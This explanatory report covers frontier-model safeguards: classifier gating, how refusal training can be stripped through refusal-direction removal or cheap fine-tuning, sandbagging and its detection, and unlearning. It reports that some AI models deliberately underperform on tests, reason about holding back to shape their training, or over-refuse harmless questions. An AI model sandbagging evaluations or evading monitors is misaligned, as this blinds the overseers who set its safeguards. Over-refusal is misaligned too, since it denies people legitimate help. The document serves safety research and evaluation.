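Someone using a jailbreak has to get past the classifiers again for every task, but approved users don't face the classifiers that have been relaxed for them. An impostor who passed the vetting, or a thief with an approved user's login, would have the restricted capability for as long as the account stayed open. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations received an earlier Mythos preview, and each new member of a verification programme adds accounts that an impostor or thief could use.

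Anthropic limits the damage by lifting safeguards one field at a time. For its first biology programme, it planned to offer Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry classifiers off but the cyber classifiers still on. It also keeps traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Some business customers can still use Fable 5.2 without this retention until a replacement monitoring system is ready.

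Someone who stole the weights would bypass the classifiers and account checks and face only any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model. Anthropic judges that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example through theft. In June, it did not believe that such states were making this a priority. The estimate applies equally to Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5.

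A developer can also copy an ability without taking the weights, by collecting a large number of answers from a strong model and training another model to imitate them. This is called distillation. The copy has only the safeguards that its maker chooses to add. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and Fable 5 passes requests to Opus 4.8 when they look like distillation.

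The ordinary fallback also helps against copying, because someone who asks about hacking to train a copy gets the weaker model's answers. But the strong model still answers ordinary programming requests, and those answers could plausibly teach the copy some of the general skill that hacking depends on.

### The argument over gating

Supporters of gating point out that attackers and defenders need the same skills. A security team may want an exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious, and a biologist may need the same knowledge for a gene therapy as someone else would for a weapon. Removing the ability from the weights would take it from all of them, while a gate lets vetted defenders keep it and lets other people get some of the benefit indirectly. For example, Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every enterprise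 customer, including those without direct access to the model.

The owner can also change the restrictions quickly. Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's safeguards, a restriction on help with building rival AI models, within two days of launch, and it cut off access to both models as soon as the export order took effect. It later loosened the biology classifiers to reduce false alarms. None of these changes required retraining the main model, and none would have been possible with weights that people had already downloaded. Some changes take longer, though. The classifier introduced in response to the Amazon report arrived when Fable 5 returned, more than two weeks after the suspension.

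A classifier that rarely misses an attack will also stop many innocent people. Suppose one session in 1,000 is a real attempt at misuse, and the classifiers catch every one. If they flag 4% of all sessions, 39 of every 40 flagged sessions are innocent. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary from the launch, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions went to Opus 4.8. Better classifiers can reduce the problem. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on another Anthropic release, reports that the share of tasks on one benchmark that set off the classifiers fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in resistance to attack.

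Vetting also leaves out people with good reasons to want the ability. In June, the government's order made access depend on nationality, and US organisations got Mythos back before anyone else. Even eligible defenders may not have applied, and it is hard to start an application while under attack. The commentary on Opus 5 describes it as surprising that Hugging Face apparently responded to the July break-in with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, although an exemption was available.

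Gating one model matters less once people can get the same ability elsewhere. Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, more than the restricted Mythos 5.1, so a developer's next general-purpose model can surpass the one it restricted. Opus 5.5 is gated too, but users could remove any safeguards from an open-weight model of that strength. Kimi K2.7 has already matched Fable 5 on the flaws in the Amazon report. Those tasks were routine, though, and even small models could partly do them. The case for gating Mythos 5 rests on harder tasks such as the Firefox exploits, where it succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

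## Does refusal training remove an ability or only stop its use?

Unlike classifiers and account checks, trained refusals stay with a model when someone steals or downloads its weights. How lasting a restriction they provide depends on whether the training removed the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject or only its tendency to answer questions about it.

### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce example responses, which are refusals for harmful requests and ordinary answers for harmless ones. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training mixture in which some of the harmless requests sound dangerous, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

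The second stage is preference training. People or another AI model judge which of several answers is better, and training makes the better ones more likely. The usual aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to request $x$. The KL term measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts against it. A refusal of a harmful request earns a high score whether or not the model still knows the answer. The KL term even works slightly against forgetting, because it penalizes any change in the answers that does not earn a better score.

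Training can also prevent a harmful answer without making the model any less able to write one. The probability of such an answer is a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harmful rest} \mid \text{compliant opening}).$$

If the first factor falls from 0.7 to 0.001, harmful answers almost disappear, even if the second factor stays the same. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that both training stages encourage this shortcut. Example refusals do not normally begin with harmful instructions and then break off. In preference training, the model learns from its own answers, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful continuation that could receive a bad score.

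### The first few words

Qi and colleagues found that safety training had mainly changed how the models of the time began their answers. The base version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, and the chat version gave none. When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma 7B, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught these models how a refusal continues, so safety training could get most of its effect by making them start one.

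On harmful answers that another model had written, the chat and base models' token-by-token predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the chat models were given the start of a harmful answer to continue, their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%.

Refusal training can also affect later parts of an answer. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and the resulting models often resisted prompt attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. Even so, such training only teaches the model what to write when someone makes a harmful request.

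### A direction in the activations

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the model's activations. At each layer, the activations for a token form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A refusal direction is an arrow in that space from the average point for harmless requests to the average point for harmful ones. If there were only two numbers, and harmless requests averaged (1, 2) and harmful ones (5, 2), the arrow would point along the first axis, and a request's position along it would indicate how much the model treats the request as something to refuse.

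Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the activations of each of 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, that controls refusal. When they suppressed activations along that direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. When they strengthened activations along it, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

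This is good evidence that refusal training had left the ability to answer in place, because suppressing a single direction adds no new knowledge. It is weaker evidence about expert knowledge, because the test requests included one for a defamatory article about a US president, which any fluent model can write.

Later work shows that a single direction is too simple an explanation of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the model cannot do the task, and finds a different direction for each, with a shared core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separated a model's detection of harm from its refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still detects that the request is harmful.

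Refusal may depend on a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites one study that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Another study it cites got past the safeguards through a single neuron.

### The answers behind the refusals

Researchers have also tried to recover the answers that models refuse to give. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, asked 26 models questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused, the researchers read the probabilities it gave to the possible answers at that moment and compared them with the survey responses. On the 29 most sensitive questions, these withheld answers scored 0.718, where 1 is a perfect match with the survey average. The answers models gave freely scored 0.690.

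One of the models, OLMo-32B, was available from successive stages of its training. Its refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it did give went from 0.599 to 0.670 and then 0.667. If the later stages had removed knowledge, accuracy should have fallen. The comparison is imperfect because the model answered a different set of questions at each stage. The questions also tested knowledge of social attitudes, so the result may not apply to a subject like virology.

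*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) similarly concludes that training models to censor political content mainly changed how they used knowledge they kept. Yi models recognized politically sensitive content but did not censor it, so learning to recognize a topic is separate from learning to decline to discuss it.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two small open-weight models the WMDP questions, which test dangerous knowledge. They asked each question in its usual multiple-choice form and several times without the answer options. The models refused some of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. The models also chose the right letter about as often on questions they tended to refuse when asked openly as on those they never refused.

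The instruction to answer with a letter prevented the refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the multiple-choice versions also produced activations much less like the refusal direction than the open versions did, though this difference was weak in the other model, Qwen3-8B. A multiple-choice WMDP score therefore measures what a model knows but is very little evidence of whether it would refuse. The letter is little use to an attacker, who would already need to have the right answer among the options.

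Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, found a similar gap for individual facts in their geography test. When the true answer was among the weaker model's candidates, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the untouched model. Over all 159 facts, the refusing models chose correctly 83.7% of the time. The weaker model's most frequent answer was right slightly more often, at 85.2%. Proud and Fram had looked at some of the facts while planning the experiment.

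### How little fine-tuning it takes

If the answers are still in the weights, a little further training should bring them back. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed this in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. The model was the most capable open-weight model at its release, and Meta had spent heavily on its safety training. Fine-tuning it took one graphics processor and less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned one refused 5. The MMLU score went from 62% before fine-tuning to 63% after.

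The fine-tuned model also refused only about a dozen of 103 requests involving copyright, which the training examples did not cover, so the fine-tuning had evidently weakened refusal in general. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals but did not grade how accurate or useful the harmful answers were.

Refusals can disappear within a few updates to a model's weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of its answers most, which fits their finding that refusal training had mainly affected those tokens.

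Researchers have since tried to make refusal harder to remove. One approach suppresses the refusal direction during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. In November 2026, Proud and Fram reported a test of this on invented facts about film directors. They trained three models this way and three with ordinary refusal training. When they tried to remove the refusal direction, the first three still refused 88.8% to 99.9% of the questions, while the other three refused none.

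Fine-tuning removed most refusals in both kinds of model. After eight steps, the smallest budget that Proud and Fram measured, all six models refused at most 20% of the questions and still wrote mostly usable text. The hardened models may have lasted a little longer than the others, since nobody checked after fewer steps. They also scored high in the first test partly because their training had prepared them for closely related attacks.

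Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a strong false signal to the weights so that an attacker looking for the refusal direction finds the decoy. This reduced the standard attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 85% to 1.8%. Attackers who adapted to the defence still succeeded up to 65% of the time, about as often as against the best training-based defence. The tests did not include fine-tuning.

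Proud and Fram also tried the decoy method, with worse results. Only 5 of their 12 defended models passed the initial checks, and an attack on those five cut refusals from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%. The attacked models gave fewer correct answers than undefended ones, but they still ranked the right director first among four candidates at least 94% of the time. The attack was designed only to stop the refusals, so how much more the models could have recalled is unclear.

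### Models with their refusals removed

Many people now use such methods on public models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. One of the tags is "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose refusal direction has been removed. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) put the number of abliterated models at over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024. It also reported that free software had made it possible for non-experts to make such models.

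These counts give a rough idea of how many modified models are available. Uploaders choose the tags, several entries may be versions of one model, and the totals do not show how many people use the models or why. Some uses are legitimate, such as security research. The modifications also do not always remove refusals completely. The maker of one modified version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, said it still refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

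GLM-5.3 shows why removable refusals are a more serious problem now than at the time of Lermen's experiment. In tests by Anthropic, it built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200. Stokel-Walker reports that after Anthropic removed them, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. Hugging Face took down one version that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but others remained in November.

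### Refusal in closed models

Refusal training can do a lot to stop a customer who can only send prompts from getting harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues compared several ways of getting older models to answer harmful requests. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Plain request | Jailbreaks written by people | Request rewritten by another AI model | Refusal direction removed from the weights |
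|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0.1% | 7.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 28.4% | 58.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 42.2% | 54.5% | 79.2% |

The last column shows results for models run without the developer's standard instructions, which anyone with the weights can leave out. Run this way, the Llama and Qwen models were about equally easy to misuse, but the Llama models held up far better against prompts alone. The quality of refusal training therefore greatly affected what a customer could get but had little effect on what someone with the weights could get. The prompt results are only lower bounds on what a customer could get.

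Current models also differ in how well their safeguards resist simple attacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The comparison covers all of Claude's safeguards together, so it does not show how much of the difference came from refusal training.

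A closed model also sometimes refuses harmless questions, and it still answers some harmful requests that are cleverly worded, such as one written as a poem. But its developer can watch for such failures and retrain it.

The developer can also add checks that run while the model is writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations still signal harm deep into a harmful answer, and that developers can use this signal to make the model return to refusing partway through. Someone running their own copy could leave this check out.

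A closed model loses some of this protection if its developer sells fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning a model on a tiny set of harmful examples, through OpenAI's public service, undermined its safety training. Even harmless data could weaken that training, so a customer might remove some of the refusals by accident.

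## How do evaluators find an ability that a model does not show?

A model may fail a virology test because it lacks the knowledge, because its safety training made it withhold information, or because it deliberately chose wrong answers. Developers use such scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they have to know which explanation is right.

Evaluators can deal with most refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version whose developer has trained away the refusals. In July 2026, Anthropic reported using one to test whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The ordinary model refused, but the helpful-only version took the test and fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need. Apparently, the ordinary model was not refusing to do something dangerous that it was able to do.

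This conclusion assumes that the helpful-only version performed as well as it could. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. A dishonest developer could train a model to sandbag, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions from regulators. A model could also sandbag without such training, for instance because a high score would bring tighter safeguards. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models deliberately underperformed without being told to, in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Developers might also cause sandbagging by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that a shallow attempt at unlearning could produce a model that still has the skill but performs badly when tested.

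### Password-locked models

When an attempt to bring out a hidden ability fails, the evaluator usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. Greenblatt and colleagues got round this with their password-locked models, in which they had hidden the abilities themselves. The training data had two parts:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(p + x + p,\; y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

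Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is the answer to imitate, and $p$ is the password, which goes before and after the problem. The answers come from a strong model, $\pi_{\text{strong}}$, when the password is present and from a weak one, $\pi_{\text{weak}}$, when it is not. In the programming task, for example, the locked model had 7 billion parameters, but without the password it wrote code like that of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to unlock it without using the password. They used its score with the password to measure how much ability there was to recover.

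The four main tasks were writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Each task had separate sets of problems for locking the model, unlocking it, and measuring the result.

Unlocking was easy when the researchers had good examples. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration, repeated many times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorize. The explanations of faulty code also improved quickly but levelled off well below the score the model reached with the password, probably because it could not imitate the reference explanations closely enough.

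Training on one branch of maths also unlocked the others. In a model locked on both maths and programming, training on examples of one helped unlock the other. This often worked even when each subject had its own password, although results on MMLU varied by subject.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden abilities without demonstrations, using reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successes as it practises. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, a checker scored the attempts, and the model trained on 64 of the best. Repeating this for up to 50 rounds recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes.

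### Conditions under which elicitation fails

Poor demonstrations limit what fine-tuning can recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from an older and weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, however many examples they were trained on. Evaluators may have no better answers to use. The researchers point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Evaluators cannot get good demonstrations of a skill that neither people nor older models have.

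Reinforcement learning fails if the model never happens to succeed. It worked much less well on the password-locked maths model, which imitated a model so bad at maths that there was little success to reinforce. A model that produced random tokens when it wasn't given the password did not improve at all.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model could exploit this weakness. A common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none scores above average, and the model learns nothing from the reward. Jang and colleagues therefore trained reasoning models to avoid good answers on chosen tasks in biosecurity and AI research. Unlike the 2024 models, these followed a deliberate strategy for underperforming. The researchers' reinforcement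 learning did not bring the skills back, and the models still did well on related tasks. Fine-tuning on example solutions quickly restored the skills.

Jang and colleagues had trained this resistance into the models. They also found that current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back to influence their training when they had enough information about it. The models were better at this reasoning than at acting on it.

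Demonstrations can also fail to bring out an ability when they don't cover the subjects or prompts on which the model hides it. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from a subject they had not locked did little to unlock the locked ones. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained a small model to fail maths problems only when the prompt mentioned an external audit. They then fine-tuned it on 50 correct solutions whose prompts did not mention an audit, which only taught it to do what it already did on such prompts. Its accuracy on prompts that mentioned an audit went from 4% to 1%.

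The 2024 locks may have been unusually easy to open because the researchers added them to finished models. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues instead built the lock in from the start of training. Unlocking those models took two to four times as much data, but all of them eventually unlocked.

### An auditing game

Evaluators of a real model do not know whether it has a lock, let alone where. Taylor and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic reproduced this situation with two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had trained them.

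One sandbagger, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on nearly everything. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when its tool list had the usual four-space indentation. It performed normally when the indentation was two spaces. The red team also gave some of the models harmless quirks to mislead the blue team.

The table shows the blue team's estimate of how likely each model was to be sandbagging. In the first phase, the team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

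| Model | What it was | Suspicion before training | Suspicion after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest 8-billion-parameter model padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

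The team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it concluded that only Cedar was fit to release. The rules rewarded confident verdicts, so the team's percentages are probably more extreme than its real opinions, but its mistakes were real. Cedar made the same kinds of errors as a weaker model, and its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. Prompts meant to reveal hidden ability raised some honest models' scores more than Cedar's.

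Probes for signs of deception in the activations did better. They gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team did not trust the scores enough to act on them.

Training on one correct solution from the test was the most effective method. It raised Cedar's scores above the level reached with the password. The blue team ran out of time before trying it on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from the password. That is a recovery share of about 2.7, so training on the solution must have done more than unlock the hidden ability.

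Honest models sometimes improved after training too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. A rise in score is therefore poor evidence that a model was sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, because they need only the score after training.

Less direct training often failed to recover hidden abilities. Training on solutions to other tasks unlocked Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but barely improved Oak's hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests nearly eliminated their refusals but did not restore the hidden skills, and most of their test scores fell. Some earlier studies had unlocked models this way, often with training examples closer to the test. According to Soopal and colleagues, one of those studies, *The Elicitation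 Game* (Hofstätter and others, 2025), also found locks that only fine-tuning could remove.

Two sandbaggers and one blue team are too few to estimate how often any of these methods works. Both sandbaggers also came from the same Llama model.

### Tests that interfere with the model

Some tests disturb the model's internal workings to try to disrupt whatever suppresses the ability. The simplest adds random noise to the weights. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that the model was hiding an ability. Models that had only been told to underperform typically doubled their scores at the best noise level. Cedar and Oak, which had been trained to underperform, improved by an average of 9% on the tasks where they sandbagged and 4% on the others. Their results varied too much to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

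Niyigaba and colleagues tried a more selective method, switching off only certain attention heads. They gave four models MMLU questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly, and measured which heads tended to vary together in each condition. Heads that normally worked in groups were less closely linked when the model was sandbagging. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered part of the missing accuracy in all four models, and more of it than switching off randomly chosen heads did. When the models were instructed to answer correctly, switching off the selected heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

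To choose the heads, however, the researchers needed honest answers for comparison, which they had because they wrote the instructions. An auditor testing a model like Cedar would not know which prompts, if any, got its best effort.

### Why test the weights of a closed model?

Changing a model's weights is a useful test even if the developer keeps them private and customers can only send prompts. Testers cannot try every prompt, and someone may find a more effective one after release. Che and colleagues borrow the engineering idea that a building should withstand several times the load anyone expects it to carry. If an ability doesn't return even when testers can alter the model, a new prompt is less likely to bring it back.

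They tested this on the 65 versions of Llama 3 8B from their unlearning experiment. They attacked each version with five prompt-based attacks and six that altered activations or weights, and recorded how much each attack raised the version's WMDP biology score. The developers of the unlearned versions had not trained them against the prompt attacks, so these attacks could stand in for ones that nobody has invented yet.

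For 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied private prompt attacks that most of the researchers had no access to. Fine-tuning did at least as well as those attacks for 60 of the 65 versions.

Gentler changes were better at predicting which versions would be vulnerable to prompt attacks. If a version's score rose when the researchers altered its activations, removed some of its weights or fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text, prompt attacks tended to work on it too. The link was weaker for the institute's private attacks, but it still held for removing weights and for training on Wikipedia text.

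The attacks also had a lot in common. Each version had 11 results, one per attack, and three combinations of those results, known as principal components, captured 89% of the variation between versions. If the attacks had worked in unrelated ways, describing that variation would have taken nearly 11 separate quantities. A tester who has tried a few different kinds of attack therefore knows a good deal about how the others will do.

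The evidence comes from one small model, and most of its 65 versions are successive stages of the same eight training runs, so they are far from independent. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine models with various kinds of refusal training. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a clear correlation between how well the two methods worked.

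If fine-tuning fails to recover an ability, prompts will probably fail too. But if fine-tuning succeeds, there may still be no prompt that would have worked, and the training may have taught the model something new.

Evaluators can underestimate a model if they treat its performance after fine-tuning as an upper limit. Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card describes a test in which the model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5 almost never managed this when the monitor could read its reasoning. An automated search for better instructions raised its success rate to 9.2%. Fine-tuning on successful examples helped less, perhaps because the examples came from a different set of tasks.

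### The sandbagging check on Mythos 5

If Mythos 5 had sandbagged on its cyber tests, its scores would understate the abilities that Fable 5's classifiers block. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 2,440 transcripts of tests for dangerous abilities. Biology tests of a helpful-only version produced 1,700 of them, because the ordinary model tends to refuse some of those tests. The other 740 came from Mythos 5 itself and covered cybersecurity and AI research. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, graded every transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes or low effort, and a researcher read the nine that it flagged.

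In six of the nine cases, the helpful-only version considered refusing but then made a serious attempt. In another, it decided against a trick that would have unfairly improved its result. The remaining two were more worrying because the model reasoned that it should not try too hard at the part of the task that involved getting around the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic could not tell whether this made the answers worse, but acknowledged that the same attitude might have hidden some ability elsewhere.

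Anthropic concluded that the final Mythos 5 showed no concerning sandbagging, and that the helpful-only version's hesitation probably had little effect on the company's conclusions. That version usually pointed out the weaknesses in its own work, and Anthropic expected its expert testers to notice and overcome any reluctance. Some of the most important biology tests also used harmless tasks, which gave the model no ethical reason to hold back. Anthropic described its sandbagging check as lightweight, and none of the tests the check covered was critical to the company's decisions about safeguards.

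The company also ran about 1,450 automated investigations of the helpful-only version to see whether removing the refusals had changed its behaviour in other ways. It found few major changes. The clearest was that the model more often said a request was wrong and then helped anyway.

These checks make some kinds of sandbagging unlikely. A model that wrote down its reasons for underperforming, or made obviously deliberate mistakes, would probably have stood out in 2,440 transcripts. In a practice round of the auditing game, the blue team caught one sandbagger this way, a model that had learned from examples of another model following instructions to underperform. Taylor and colleagues think the models of late 2025 probably could not have reliably escaped detection without special training.

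A model that underperformed as smoothly as Cedar would probably pass, though, because a grader that reads transcripts would find only plausible mistakes. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the underperformance either. Errors during Mythos 5's training exposed some of its reasoning to grading, which could teach a model to leave things out. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 is probably harder to monitor than its recent Opus models. Testing the helpful-only version would not settle whether the model was hiding an ability, since Cedar and Oak kept their abilities hidden after losing their refusals.

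The best evidence against silent sandbagging would come from fine-tuning the model on correct solutions to the same tests and measuring how much its score rose. This requires known solutions, and evaluators may have none for a task that only the newest model might be able to do, such as designing an original experiment.

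## What does unlearning erase, and how much comes back?

Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that a model refuses to share or hides on tests. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge so that it can't be brought back. Li and colleagues argued that an unlearned model would lack the dangerous knowledge even if someone got past its refusals. They reported that neither attack prompts nor probes of the activations could recover what an early version of their method had removed. They were considering closed models, whose developers can run unlearning after any fine-tuning a customer orders. When later researchers fine-tuned unlearned models, the models usually regained most of the test score they had lost, sometimes after a single update to the weights.

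### Raising the loss on the forget set

Most unlearning methods continue to train the finished model, with an objective in two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize the total. The forget part falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain part rises if the model gets worse on the retain set, and $\lambda$ balances the two.

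Gradient difference is the simplest version. Ordinary training lowers a loss $\ell_\theta$, which for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Gradient difference lowers this loss on the retain set $D_r$ and raises it on the forget set $D_f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\big[\ell_\theta(x)\big] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\ell_\theta(x)\big].$$

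The number $\gamma$ sets how hard the training pushes towards forgetting. If the probability of a correct token falls from 0.5 to 0.01, its loss rises from about 0.7 to 4.6, and it keeps rising without limit as the probability approaches zero. The objective therefore keeps rewarding changes long after the model has stopped giving the right answers, and those changes can damage weights the model uses for everything else.

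Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method from 2024, weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. It adapts preference training to the case where there is a bad answer and no good one to compare it with. Its forget part is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

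where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the unwanted answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gave it. If $r$ is the ratio of the two, each answer gets the same push as in plain loss-raising, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This multiplier is 1 at the start. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made each of an answer's 20 tokens ten times less likely. Then $r$ is $10^{-20}$, $r^\beta$ is 0.01, and the multiplier is about 0.02, so the training has almost stopped working on that answer. A later variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and uses the average loss per token, so that an answer's length matters less.

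### Misdirecting the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations instead of its answers. Li and colleagues introduced it with WMDP, at first in a version called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. It trains the model so that any text on the unwanted subject produces nearly the same meaningless activations at a chosen layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \big\| h_\theta(t) - c\,u \big\|^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \big\| h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \big\|^2\right].$$

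$h_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations that the model being trained computes for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ is the corresponding list from a frozen copy of the original model. $u$ is a fixed random vector of length 1, and $c$ sets the length of the target $c\,u$. The sums run over the $|x|$ tokens of each text. The forget term is small when activations on forget-set text are close to the target. The retain term is small when activations on other text stay close to the original model's, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term.

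Suppose each token had only two activations. Then $u$ might be (0.6, 0.8), and with $c = 20$ the target would be (12, 16). If a token in a virology paper has activations (3, −1), its squared distance from the target is 81 + 289 = 370, and training pushes this distance towards zero. For a token in a cookery book with activations (2, 5), training penalises any change from those values.

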